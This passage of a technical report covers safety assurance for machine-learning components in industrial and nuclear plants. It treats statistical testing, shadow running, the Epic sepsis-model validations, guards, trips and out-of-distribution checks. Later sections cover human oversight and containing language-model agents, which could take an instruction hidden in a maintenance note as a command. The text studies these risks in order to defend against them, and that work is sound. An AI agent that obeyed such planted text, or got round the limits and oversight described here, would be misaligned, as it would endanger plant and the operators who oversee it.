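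Consecutive healthy minutes are nearly the same test of the monitor, because false alarms tend to persist. If the conditions that cause false alarms typically last a day, the million minutes amount to about 694 independent trials. The record would then be compatible with false alarms on one day in 231, which is more than one day a year. If cold water causes the false alarms, the owner has only two winters of relevant data.

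The condition that the system must not change is hard to meet during development. According to Adelard, correcting an error in a trained model affects its behaviour on all inputs and is likely to introduce new errors, so developers have to repeat all the testing after each change. If they retrain the monitor after it misses the twentieth fault, they have to restart the count from zero.

They also need new faults. Imagine that the developers try 20 versions of the model on the same 29 faults. Each version misses 10 per cent of faults, and their errors are unrelated. The chance that at least one version catches all 29 is

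1 − (1 − 0.047)^20 ≈ 0.62

The developers could then present that version and its perfect record. Versions of one model usually make similar mistakes, so the real chance would be lower. The owner should still ask how many versions the developers tested on the final set of faults.

Engineers can infer much more from each test of conventional software than from a test of a learned model. To check the low-flow trip, they can test flows just above and just below the limit and conclude that it works at other flows, because the program makes a single comparison. Adelard warns that this reasoning may fail for a learned model. Engineers may not be able to find its boundaries, and some models have behaved badly on inputs far from any expected boundary. A test with 299 faults can therefore support a miss rate below 1 per cent without indicating which faults the monitor would miss.

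### Weld radiographs in the ONR sandbox

One proposal in ONR's 2025–26 sandbox, from Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C, had a statistical target of this kind. Their radiographers examine films of welds for pores, wormholes and lack of fusion, because a bad weld could leak radioactive material.

The companies propose to use two static classifiers trained by supervised learning. A detector would sort the films into "cleared" and "with defects", and a grader would then sort the defects into "actionable" and "acceptable". A radiographer would review every film with an actionable defect but only periodically check a sample of the cleared films, so most clearances would go unreviewed.

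The target is to detect 90 per cent of actionable defects at 95 per cent confidence, which ONR describes as the current industry standard. By the arithmetic above, detecting all of 29 actionable defects, or 45 of 46, would be enough. The defects would have to be separate and of the sizes and types that real welding produces. A test on 29 large pores would be easy and would show little about whether the system can detect fine cracks or a thin line where the metal has not fused.

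The target has to apply to the two classifiers together. The radiographer sees an actionable defect only if the detector detects it and the grader then classifies it as actionable. If each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the pair catches only 81 per cent of actionable defects. For the pair to catch 90 per cent, each needs a success rate of about 95 per cent.

Real defects are scarce because the manufacturing is good. ONR recommends that developers consider from the start whether data from other applications, or synthetic data, would be suitable. The companies have images of each defect type, but neither the training set nor the test set contains any normal images.

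Without images of defect-free welds, the test cannot measure false alarms. A detector that labelled every film "with defects" would catch every defect in the test. The developers also have no basis for choosing an operating point, because they can measure missed defects but not false alarms. Images of defects usually include some sound metal, so the detector may still learn something about good welds, but nobody can tell how much until it is tested on films of defect-free welds.

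The missing false-alarm rate determines whether the system is worth having. If 100 of 10,000 films show an actionable defect, a system that detects 90 per cent of them misses ten, whatever its false-alarm rate. If it also flags 5 per cent of the other films, the radiographer reviews 585 films in total. If it flags 50 per cent, the radiographer reviews 5,040. The companies' rough estimate of the benefit, £20 million for a typical new power station project, presumably depends on a rate closer to 5 per cent.

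In the sandbox's waste-sorting proposal, a model would pick out particular items of nuclear waste, a job that people now do by eye. It currently detects about 80 per cent of them. The companies want to match the record of the existing process, which combines human inspection with gamma checks and has sent no items to the wrong category.

The two figures measure different things, because a separate gamma detector would verify the items the model had picked out. An owner comparing the methods would also need to know how many items the people had sorted, because no errors in 300 items is compatible with an error rate of 1 per cent, and no errors in 30,000 with a rate of 0.01 per cent.

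### Seeded faults and simulation

Waiting for enough faults to occur naturally could take decades, so engineers use a *seeded-fault test*, in which they introduce a fault deliberately and observe whether the system finds it. At the pump, technicians could partly close a valve to imitate a blockage, open a small drain to imitate a leaking seal, or fit a bearing that has worn out elsewhere. They would do this on a test loop or while the plant was shut down, so that a missed fault could do no harm.

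Seeded faults solve the labelling problem described earlier, because the technicians know exactly when each one began. The faults also test the whole chain from sensor to changeover command. With several test loops, a supplier could run 59 faults of each kind in months instead of decades.

A seeded fault may not resemble a natural one. Closing a valve in ten seconds does not reproduce the effect of weed collecting on a screen over a week, and models trained on artificially damaged bearings have done poorly on naturally worn ones. Fitting the same worn bearing 59 times would also test the system on only one bearing. The owner needs a pump engineer to judge how the seeded faults differ from natural ones, and at least a few natural faults to check that judgement.

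Engineers can also add the recorded signature of an old fault to live readings. This tests the software safely on a running plant, but it bypasses the sensors, so it would not reveal that a vibration sensor had come loose from its mounting.

Running more simulated tests does not show how well a monitor catches faults that the simulator cannot generate. A computer can run 2,995 simulated faults overnight, and if the monitor catches them all, the owner can be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than 0.1 per cent of the faults that simulator generates. But if one real fault in 20 is unlike anything in the simulator and the monitor misses all of these, it will miss at least 5 per cent of real faults.

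*Trustworthiness modeling and evaluation for a nearly autonomous management and control system* (Wang, Lin and Dinh, 2024) describes a system that recommends actions to the operators of advanced reactors. Its neural networks can be trained and tested on simulated data, and they may fail in conditions that the data do not cover. The design therefore includes two checks during operation. One estimates how uncertain a network is and treats high uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. The other compares the reactor's measured state with the state the system predicted, and signals the operator to shut the reactor down if the difference is too large.

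The comparison with measurements is easier to justify than the uncertainty check. Adelard's doubts about models' own confidence values apply to the uncertainty check too, since a network may be wrong about how unfamiliar its inputs are. Wang and colleagues combine the results of both checks with evidence from development to calculate how far people can trust the system. In their demonstration, they assume that the system always finds the best strategy and always has a suitable model available, so an owner would need separate evidence for both assumptions.

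### Shadow running

*Shadow running* means operating the system on live data and recording its outputs without acting on them. The pump monitor receives the real readings every minute and logs "change over" when its score exceeds the threshold, but the pumps do not respond. Technicians carry on with their usual rounds.

This is the best available test for false alarms because it uses the plant's own water, sensors and electrical noise. The requirement allows an average of one needless changeover a year. If needless changeovers occur at random at exactly that rate, the chance of none in three years is e^(−3), or 5 per cent. Three years without one therefore support the claim that the monitor meets the requirement, at 95 per cent confidence. Three months without one provide very little support, because a monitor that averages one a year has a 78 per cent chance of the same result.

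Shadow running is much weaker evidence about missed faults. The pump develops two faults a year on average, and there is a 14 per cent chance that it develops none in a given year. The owner can use seeded faults to estimate the miss rate and shadow running to estimate the false-alarm rate. Both tests must use the same model and the same threshold. Otherwise a supplier could report few misses at a low threshold and few false alarms at a high one, even though no single threshold achieved both.

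The period before the monitor has authority also provides evidence that is hard to get later. Once the monitor is switching pumps, each changeover stops the suspect pump before it fails, so nobody sees how long it would have lasted. During shadow running, the pump keeps going after the monitor logs a fault. If technicians independently find the same fault two days later, the owner learns that the warning was correct and how early it came. Leaving the pump running adds no risk compared with having no monitor, as long as the technicians would not otherwise have known about the fault, but technicians who read a convincing warning in the log can hardly ignore it.

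Shadow running cannot show what happens when the monitor acts. The standby pump may fail to start, or the changeover may disturb the readings so much that the monitor immediately triggers another. Engineers can test the equipment separately, without a fault or the model, by sending it the changeover command many times. To test how the monitor and the equipment interact, they need trials in which the monitor switches the pumps itself.

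ONR supports learning from such trials and from early operation, provided the system can fail safely. Operators could then relax any extra early controls that prove needlessly burdensome, but the plant's designers must allow for this from the start. If they leave no access for a technician to take vibration readings by hand, the owner cannot use those readings as a check during the first year.

### Why trained models strain both parts of the British justification

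Statistical tests of this kind would be only part of the evidence for a conventional computer-based safety system at a British nuclear site. The owner would also have to provide evidence of production excellence and independent confidence-building measures, both described earlier.

For production excellence, ONR's principles call for technical design in line with accepted standards, a modern quality management system, and a comprehensive test programme that checks every function. This works for conventional software because a reviewer can compare the design with the specification and the code with the design, so each stage of development can reveal mistakes from the stage before. A trained model has nothing that corresponds to the detailed design. The reviewer could inspect every internal number in the pump monitor without discovering that it confuses cold water with a blockage.

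Following a good process is therefore weaker evidence that a learned model will work. A developer can keep careful records, control every version of the data and still produce a monitor that misses seal leaks. Adelard expects much existing good practice to still apply, but cautions that any definition of good practice for AI development may quickly go out of date.

Independent confidence-building should include a complete check of the finished software by a separate team, preferably using different methods from the developers, and a "searching analysis" of the final system. Some of this is still possible with machine learning. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can prove that the code that executes the model will not crash, but not that the model recognises a worn bearing. In 2021 Adelard also asked how assessors could check a specification embedded in the training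 data, and what statistical testing by an independent team would mean when developers already used similar tests to build the model.

This last question raises doubt about whether having two parts serves its purpose. If the developers and the independent team both rely on black-box tests and use the owner's 20 recorded faults, the second result adds almost nothing to the first. The independent team could keep its tests partly different by seeding its own faults, choosing its own operating conditions and having a different engineer decide when each fault began. It could also check things unrelated to the model's accuracy, such as whether the system responds correctly to a dead sensor.

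The two-part scheme was already ambiguous before AI. In the 2021 study for ONR, Adelard found three ways to read it. In the first, each part is enough by itself to show that the system is fit for purpose. In the second, production excellence shows this alone, and the independent work targets weak points in production excellence. In the third, production excellence covers only the process and its documents, and the independent assessment has to show that the system is fit for purpose.

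The owner of a learned model has to know which reading applies. Under the last reading, the independent team carries the main burden of proof, and black-box testing can rarely meet that burden for a system with high safety significance. Adelard's 2026 study still lists the limitations of testing, and possible alternatives, as a subject for research.

### What happened when hospitals tested a sepsis monitor

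Independent tests can give very different results from a developer's own. A well-documented case comes from American hospitals. In 2018 the health-records company Epic Systems released a model that repeatedly scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic has since produced a new version, so the case is partly out of date.

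Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the stays. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where guessing scores 0.5, and they judged this substantially worse than Epic had reported. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a later review, reports that the model in this study identified 33 per cent of sepsis cases and that 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. Alerts for randomly chosen patients would have been correct about 7 per cent of the time.

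Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The results differed partly because Epic and the study defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition based on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Similarly, an owner who tested the pump monitor against repair invoices could get a good score for predicting when the plant paid for a bearing rather than when the bearing failed.

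The model also used antibiotic prescriptions as an input. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so part of the model's apparent predictive ability may have come from the judgment of the doctors it was supposed to warn. Similarly, a pump monitor that received maintenance work orders could appear to predict faults that technicians had already found.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model gave areas under the ROC curve from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a locally trained model that uses a clinical definition of sepsis.

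Epic's claims for the new version have proved much more accurate than its claims for the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version outperformed the original at every site, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

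The new version performed well on average but was not equally useful at every site. To identify 60 per cent of sepsis patients, one site needed a threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale and another needed 37. A single threshold recommended by the supplier could therefore have produced too many alerts at one hospital and too many misses at another. At the University of Michigan, the study had to exclude 30 per cent of sepsis cases because the patients became septic within the first hour, before the blood count required by the model was available. If these cases count as missed, the threshold that identified 60 per cent of the remaining cases identified only about 42 per cent of all cases.

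The same model's measured accuracy also depended heavily on the unit of counting. It scored each patient every 15 minutes. At Michigan, 13 per cent of the patients it flagged developed sepsis at some point during their stay. But when Wong and colleagues treated every score as a separate prediction about the next four hours, only 2 per cent of the scores above the threshold were correct. A pump supplier could create a similar difference by reporting results per minute when the owner needs them per fault.

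The study was not a pure shadow test, because the new version was already sending alerts while the old one ran silently. Alerts may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the new version seem more accurate than it was. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after it was introduced, so a large distortion is less likely. Running both versions silently would have been better, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A plant that has already cut its inspection rounds would face the same obstacle if it wanted to take its monitor out of service for a fair test.

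The bearing studies found a similar fall in performance when researchers used different bearings for training and testing, but they compared laboratory tests with one another, not a supplier's claims with results in the field. A field study on the scale of the hospital ones would need many plants. The 2021 study included about 2,550 cases of sepsis, and the pump would take 1,275 years to produce that many faults. A hundred similar pumps would take about 13 years. Owners could pool their results for a more precise average, but the variation between hospitals suggests that each owner would still have to test the monitor on its own pump.

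## Limiting what a wrong decision can do

A monitor that catches 29 test faults in a row may still miss nearly one in ten in service, so the owner has to arrange the plant so that a mistake does little harm. One way is to add a *guard*, a simple, separately justified limit or check that blocks or overrides the AI component's output. The limit of two changeovers an hour is a guard on the pump monitor. The low-flow trip acts on the plant itself, regardless of the monitor's output.

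### Three ways to justify a component that can fail

Adelard's three claims about a hazard from an AI component place different demands on the rest of the plant.

| Claim | What the owner has to show |
|---|---|
| The plant tolerates the failure | The outputs have a known range; the plant stays safe whatever the model produces within it, in any order, and also if the model produces nothing |
| Something else prevents the harm | Another part of the system detects the danger, acts in time, brings the plant to a safe condition and does not fail for the same reason as the model |
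| The benefit outweighs the remaining risk | The risk is lower with the AI than without it; the remaining risk is tolerable; no reasonable alternative would do better |

Tolerating wrong outputs depends on limits that hold whatever the model does. Adelard describes limits set by the component's design (a 16-bit whole number can take only a fixed range of values), by conventional software that caps the output, or by a physical stop on a valve. The plant then keeps running without a check on whether each output is correct.

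An owner can test this claim by imagining the worst model the limits permit. At the pump, a broken model could make the full two changeovers an hour it is allowed, or 17,520 a year. If one changeover in 1,000 interrupts the flow, the trip must act about 17.5 times a year. A trip that fails once in 100 demands would then leave the equipment unprotected about once in six years, whereas the owner's target is once in 500 years. A model that never switched pumps would also miss the target, because the trip would have to act on two faults a year and would leave the equipment unprotected once in 50 years.

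The pump monitor fails the test. Changeovers that are harmless individually can cause harm cumulatively, and a cap on outputs doesn't help when the monitor produces no output but should. The claim suits a narrower task, such as choosing settings within a range where engineers have shown every combination to be safe.

Conventional equipment can prevent harm from a wrong decision by detecting danger to the plant, which is often much easier than detecting that the model is wrong. If the equipment could detect the model's errors, the owner could use it instead of the model. The low-flow trip can measure the flow even though it cannot diagnose a worn bearing. However, it acts only after the cooling has begun to fail, and it stops production.

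To test this claim, technicians can disconnect the monitor, reduce the flow both slowly and suddenly, and check that the trip shuts the equipment down before it overheats. They should repeat the test while disabling, one at a time, the items that the monitor and the trip share, such as a power supply.

The benefit claim can need little test evidence. Suppose technicians on their rounds find half of all developing faults in time. A monitor that replaces the rounds lowers the risk if it misses fewer than half. Catching five test faults in a row would support that at 95 per cent confidence, since a monitor that missed half would catch all five only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). If a fixed vibration alarm would find 70 per cent of faults, the monitor has to find more than that, and supporting this claim takes nine in a row. Supporting a miss rate under 5 per cent takes 59.

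The comparison is weak because an owner with two faults a year may not know whether the rounds find half of them or nine in ten. If they find nine in ten, the monitor would have to catch 29 in a row to show that it does better. Doing better than the rounds is also not enough. A monitor that missed 40 per cent of faults would improve on rounds that find only half, but would leave the equipment unprotected once in 125 years. Adelard adds that a marginal benefit on some inputs is unlikely to satisfy ALARP, particularly if the AI brings significant new hazards.

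For the pump, the owner needs the prevention claim to meet the target and the benefit claim to explain why the plant has a learned monitor at all.

### Checking the inputs

Automatic checks can examine the model's inputs, internal workings or outputs. Adelard calls these environment, health and behaviour monitors respectively.

An environment monitor stops the AI from acting when conditions are outside its operating envelope. Checking each reading against a fixed range will catch a broken thermometer, but it can miss a combination of readings that is absent from the training data. For example, flow at 60 per cent of the pump's rating and water at 5 °C are each within range, but the training data may contain no cold day with low flow.

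An owner can specify that a camera-based model works only in good light, but checking whether a picture meets that condition is far harder than checking a temperature. Adelard suggests changing the surroundings instead, for example by installing extra lamps and a light meter, which gives the owner a reading to check.

A stricter monitor could let the model act only on inputs very close to those in its tests. This would be easier to justify, but it would remove much of the reason for using machine learning, which is that a model can deal with new cases.

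### Why confidence scores are not probabilities

A health monitor checks for signs that the model is performing poorly. Many models return a confidence value with each answer. Developers may train the model to produce this value, or derive it from the strength of the output signal or from whether the answer stays the same when they change the input slightly. None of these values is a probability, and Adelard warns against using them in reliability calculations.

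A common way of calculating confidence shows why. Suppose a model gives "worn bearing" a raw score of 4 and "leaking seal" a raw score of 1. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

confidence in "worn bearing" = e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e¹) ≈ 95 per cent

If the developers double every raw score, the model still chooses the same answers and is right just as often. But its confidence in this example rises to e⁸ ÷ (e⁸ + e²), or 99.8 per cent. The confidence value alone therefore does not show how often the model is right.

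Developers can adjust the scores so that answers given with 95 per cent confidence are right 95 per cent of the time on a test set. The adjustment is useful but needs many examples, and it holds only while the plant produces a similar mix of cases. The formula also has to divide its total between the labelled faults, so a fault with no label, such as the leaking heat-exchanger tube in the simulator study, may be classified as a leaking seal with 99 per cent confidence.

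### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Other health monitors are designed to recognise inputs unlike the training data (*out-of-distribution detection*). With a reliable method, the monitor could hand over to someone else just before it went wrong. Adelard concluded in March 2026 that owners should not rely heavily on such methods. They all assume that the training data have the same distribution as the data in service, and some make the model less accurate. Adelard advises making the model itself more robust and working out what would happen if an unfamiliar input got through.

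*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a large family of these methods has a basic flaw. The methods reuse a classifier trained on known categories and look for high uncertainty, or for internal features far from those of the training examples. A classifier trained on cats and dogs has learned only the features that separate cats from dogs, so it may misclassify an aeroplane with high confidence because it happens to have one of them, or be very uncertain about an ordinary animal that looks a little like both. Li and colleagues found that larger models, more data and training on sample outliers did not remove the flaw.

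Wang and colleagues put a figure on how far people can trust the two checks in their reactor adviser. If the inputs are familiar and the measurements match the prediction, the team has 79 per cent confidence that the recommendation is correct. The figure comes almost entirely from four factors:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.79

The limits on how far a measurement may differ from the prediction rest on expert judgement, and the two factors of 0.9 express the team's confidence in those limits. The factors of 0.99 concern the check for unfamiliar inputs, so better limits would improve the result more than a better check would. The calculation also assumes that another system, which the team had not built, can detect failed sensors.

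Even the 0.99 needs careful reading. One of these factors is the share of accepted states that really were familiar, and this share can be high when the check is poor. Suppose 5 per cent of inputs are unfamiliar, and the check accepts 99 per cent of the familiar ones and 20 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. The share of accepted inputs that are familiar is then

(0.95 × 0.99) ÷ (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20) ≈ 0.99

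The check lets through one in five unfamiliar inputs and still scores 99 per cent. An owner should ask what share of unfamiliar inputs it stops and which kinds the developers tested.

### Checking the outputs

A behaviour monitor checks the machine-learning system's output against fixed rules, such as a maximum valve opening or a minimum time between changeovers. It is usually the easiest automatic check to justify because it does not depend on the training data. But it cannot catch every error, because a needless changeover uses the same command as a necessary one, and when the system misses a fault there is no command to check.

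In some tasks, conventional software can check whether a proposed action is safe even though it could not have found the action. Adelard gives the example of testing a planned sequence of actions on a *digital twin*, a simulation kept in step with the real plant. The AI can then be useful even if most of its plans are bad, as long as the simulation rejects those plans, so the safety argument depends on the simulation's reliability instead of the model's.

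### Tight limits and useful systems

Adelard distinguishes the region in which the plant is safe from the region in which the AI is effective. The system should operate where the two overlap. Guards that exclude much of the overlap make the system safe but of little use, while guards that are too loose can let it leave the safe region before anything stops it.

The pump's owner could tighten the limit from two changeovers an hour to one a week. Even a broken model could then make only 52 changeovers a year, and needless switching would leave the equipment unprotected about once in 1,900 years. But each needless changeover would lock the monitor out for seven days. The monitor has three days to act on a new fault, so it would miss any fault that began in the first four days of a lockout. With five needless changeovers a year, it would miss faults that began on any of 20 days, or 5.5 per cent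 of the year. The limit alone would use up the 5 per cent of faults that the owner had allowed for failures of the changeover equipment.

A better rule would keep the weekly limit but let a technician lift it after inspecting the pump. If the technician did so within a day, the monitor would still have at least two days to act on a new fault.

Google made a similar trade when it automated the cooling of its data centres. It first used a learned system that recommended settings to operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Google and DeepMind, 2018) describes a later version that acts directly. Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system then chooses the actions that should use the least energy within a set of safety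 constraints.

The AI, which runs in the cloud, checks its chosen actions against constraints that the data-centre operators have defined. The local control system then checks them against its own constraints before carrying them out. The AI also discards actions in which it has low confidence. This use of confidence is easier to defend than most, because the fixed constraints still apply if the confidence value is wrong.

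Google reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent after several months. The engineers had confined the system to a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting that this would reduce the savings. The figures are the company's own and do not measure how often the guards intervened.

Google and DeepMind later applied the approach to commercial buildings, where they had less control over the surrounding equipment. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live experiments at two sites with the building-systems company Trane Technologies. The savings were about 9 and 13 per cent. Keeping within the constraints was one of the main difficulties. The experiments show that the method can work outside Google's own sites, but an owner could not assume that the 30 per cent saving would carry over.

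### Safe states, and the harm that protection can do

A guard that blocks an action has to leave the plant in a *safe state*, a condition that staff can hold without harm after a failure. For the equipment in the pump example, the safe state is shutdown. Shutdown alone would not be enough for a nuclear reactor, whose fuel still produces heat and needs cooling after the reactor has stopped.

Some safe states are safe only for a limited time. When the monitor's readings are unreliable, it leaves the running pump alone and raises an alarm. This is sensible for one shift, because the chance of a new fault beginning in the next eight hours is only about 0.2 per cent. Over a month, the chance rises to about 15 per cent, so the owner has to specify how long the plant may run without the monitor and who takes over in the meantime.

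Google's design has a good fallback because rule-based control can run the cooling without the AI. If the AI breaks a safety constraint, the system automatically moves to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes in the plant. Adelard notes that many AI systems have no conventional fallback because they do something ordinary software cannot. They usually have to hand control to a person, which creates other difficulties.

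Shutting down can also do damage, because stopping hot equipment suddenly strains the metal and operators then have to restart it. Suppose one emergency shutdown in 1,000 damages the cooled equipment as badly as overheating would. A health monitor that shut the equipment down needlessly twice a year would add 0.002 damaging events a year. This equals the owner's target for loss of protection, so adding the monitor would double the risk.

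Wang and colleagues' design could have this problem because it signals for a reactor shutdown whenever an input is unfamiliar. If the check for unfamiliar inputs is too sensitive, operators will receive shutdown signals in conditions that are merely unusual. Adelard's route map points out more generally that an AI system with no safety function can still raise the risk if frequent false alarms put stress on operators or other plant systems.

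### When two layers fail together

The low-flow trip makes the monitor's missed faults acceptable, as long as the trip still works when the monitor fails. If the monitor misses 10 per cent of two faults a year and the trip fails once in 100 demands, the equipment has 0.002 unprotected events a year, which matches the owner's target of one in 500 years.

That sum treats the two failures as independent. Suppose the monitor and the trip share a flow sensor that has begun to read too high. When the real flow falls too low, the reading still looks normal, so the model raises no alarm and the trip does not act. A check for frozen readings would not catch this fault, because the sensor still responds to changes in flow.

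If the shared sensor disables the trip in 10 per cent of the misses, the sum changes:

- Misses in which the sensor has disabled the trip: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 a year, all unprotected.
- Other misses: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0018 unprotected events a year.
- Total: 0.0218 a year, or about once in 46 years.

The risk is about 11 times higher, although the monitor misses no more faults than before and the trip is just as reliable in its own tests. A better trip would hardly reduce the risk, as the next table shows.

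| Misses in which the shared sensor disables the trip | Unprotected events a year if the trip otherwise fails once in 100 demands | If it fails once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0020 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 0.0040 | 0.0022 |
| 10% | 0.0218 | 0.0202 |

Even a 1 per cent overlap doubles the risk with the ordinary trip and multiplies it by 11 with the better one. A second flow sensor for the trip alone would probably be worth more than a trip with ten times the reliability. The owner could go further and base the trip on a different measurement, such as the temperature of the cooled equipment.

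Sensors are only one thing that can make separate equipment fail together. A technician may calibrate both flow sensors against the same faulty reference, or weed may block the inlets of both pumps, in which case even a correct decision to switch pumps will not help. Adelard notes that copies of one AI system can also share a fault. If an owner installs the same model on 100 pumps, the monitors are not independent, and a cold week that causes errors in one may cause errors in all of them.

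### A gamma detector behind an image classifier

The British waste-sorting proposal shows why the position of a second layer matters. An image classifier that detects about 80 per cent of the target items would replace inspection by eye, and a gamma detector that uses no AI would then verify the items the classifier found.

ONR describes the arrangement as part of *defence in depth*, in which several independent layers would all have to fail before harm occurred. The gamma detector is a good second layer for one kind of mistake. It measures radiation while the classifier uses appearance, so it can catch an item that looks right but has the wrong activity.

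A gamma detector gives no protection against missed items if it examines only what the classifier has picked out. Out of 1,000 items that the system should find, the classifier would find 800. The other 200 would never reach the detector, so even a perfect one could not recover them.

If a second gamma check on the remaining waste detected 99 per cent of the 200 missed items, two would remain. But an item buried under other waste is hard to see and partly shielded from the detector. If 20 of the 200 were buried too deeply for either method, about 22 would remain. As with a shared sensor, both methods can miss the same items, even though they have no equipment in common.

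The companies want to sort waste faster without losing accuracy, and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority estimates that wide use of the technology at its sites could save more than £400 million. ONR warns that AI could create a new risk of placing waste in the wrong category. The case for the technology will depend more on what happens to the items the classifier misses than on raising it from 80 to 85 per cent.

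### Language-model agents connected to plant

A large language model produces text, and an *agent* built on one can also use software tools to act. Engineers have begun to experiment with agents that read plant data and choose control actions. Adelard's tolerance claim seems to cover these agents, because if every permitted output is safe, the type of model does not matter.

This reasoning holds for an agent with one narrow control, but not for an agent with many. A language model that could only move a valve between two safe positions would be no more dangerous than a random number generator connected to the same valve. But an agent that could set any one of ten valves to any of 20 positions at each step would have 200 possible commands per step, and about 10²³ possible sequences of ten commands. Engineers could not check them all, and some sequences would be harmful even though each command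 in them is safe on its own.

A limit on control actions, such as valve positions, does not contain an agent that can also write software, change alarm settings or send messages to operators. Such an agent's inputs can also be harder to guard, because a maintenance note has no permitted range as a temperature does, and the agent could mistake a sentence in the note for an instruction.

Adelard's category of full autonomy includes agents. A monitor on a fully autonomous system could react only after the plant had entered an unsafe state. Adelard therefore expects such systems to be used only where they have no safety significance or where outside constraints limit everything they can do.

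Experiments have mostly relied on checking each proposed action before the agent takes it. In *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025), Gill, Vyas and colleagues connected language-model agents to a digital twin of a mixing module. The agents interpreted the state of the module and proposed control actions, which the twin tested in simulation. If an action failed the test, the system prompted the agents to try again. The agents controlled the module and found an effective response to a clogged pipe after a few further prompts.

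The result supports separating the proposal from the check, since the agents' first proposals could be wrong without causing harm. It is weak evidence of safety in a working plant, because one type of fault in one module reveals little about how often the agents would fail elsewhere, and the protection depends on how accurately the twin represents a clogged pipe. A twin that wrongly predicted a safe outcome would let a harmful action through. Using a second language model as the checker would not solve this problem, because both models might make the same mistake.

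An owner could let an agent help with the pump on much the same terms as the present monitor. The agent could read the logs and request a changeover, but conventional software would apply the same limits to each request. The agent could not change those limits or the settings of the low-flow trip. Because a changeover would be the only command available to the agent, the earlier calculations would still apply, and the owner would still need to show how many faults the agent misses.

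## What people do when nobody reviews each decision

Guards and trips work without anybody watching, but they cannot detect that a monitor has become less accurate or take it out of service. *Human oversight* means watching a system, correcting it and stopping it when necessary. According to Adelard, its main aim is to prevent failures, control them or recover from them in time, and a secondary aim is to help people investigate incidents and improve the system.

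The pump monitor makes 525,600 decisions a year, and a person would have to approve each one if every decision were reviewed. Adelard calls a system *human-in-the-loop* when a person mediates all of its decisions or the key ones. It considers this the most realistic arrangement for nuclear plants, but accepts that it may not suit systems that decide rapidly or process a lot of data. In *human-on-the-loop* oversight, a person supervises the system and steps in when necessary. The pump monitor needs human-on-the-loop oversight, which can involve several jobs.

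### Five forms of oversight

| Form | Work at the pump | Information needed | Skill needed | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto within a time limit | Cancel an announced changeover | The reason for it, the state of both pumps and the time left | Judging a pump from its readings | Minutes, at any hour |
| Handling of exceptions | Take over when the monitor loses a reading | What has failed and what the monitor has stopped doing | Running the pumps by hand | Minutes to hours |
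| Sample review | Examine a fraction of past decisions | Stored readings, outputs and the pump's true condition | Expert diagnosis | Days or weeks |
| Supervision of overall performance | Compare missed faults and needless changeovers with their limits | Records covering months or years | Statistics and knowledge of the plant | Weeks or months |
| Authority to switch off | Stop the monitor and restart the inspection rounds | A rule for when to stop, and the risk of running without the monitor | Weighing one risk against another | Minutes in an emergency, otherwise days |

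An operator on shift can cancel a changeover, but cannot tell from one shift that the monitor now misses twice as many faults as before. An engineer who studies the yearly figures could discover this, but is not on duty at night to cancel a changeover. An assurance case that claims "human oversight" therefore has to state which of these jobs it means, who does it, and who covers nights and holidays.

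Whether operators use their authority to switch off an AI system also depends on how managers treat those who do. The operators of the ENEOS distillation column could switch off the AI at any time, yet they telephoned to ask permission. An operator who expects a reprimand for lost production may wait too long to switch the system off.

### What the EU and ONR ask for

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the EU AI Act's provision on human oversight, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can:

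- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The article does not generally require a person to check each output before it takes effect. It requires separate confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems, so the pump monitor could comply while making unreviewed decisions.

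Two of the duties, reversing the monitor's decisions and stopping it, are harder to meet at the pump than they look. Operators can reverse a needless changeover by switching back, but when the monitor misses a fault, there is no action to reverse. A stop button can halt the monitor immediately, but the pump then runs unwatched, so the stopping procedure has to include sending technicians back on their rounds.

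Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between suppliers and the organisations that use their systems. This matters because only the plant's owner can decide how many screens one operator has to watch at night, even if the supplier puts a warning in the manual.

ONR's sandbox findings deal more with working arrangements. They call for clearly defined roles and decision limits for people and AI, and for systems that show users what the AI is doing, what its limits are and when a person has to intervene. They also mention the difficulty of maintaining attention, avoiding fatigue and managing urgent handovers. A plant could formally satisfy each item of Article 14 and still fail on these points if its operators were too busy or tired to use the controls.

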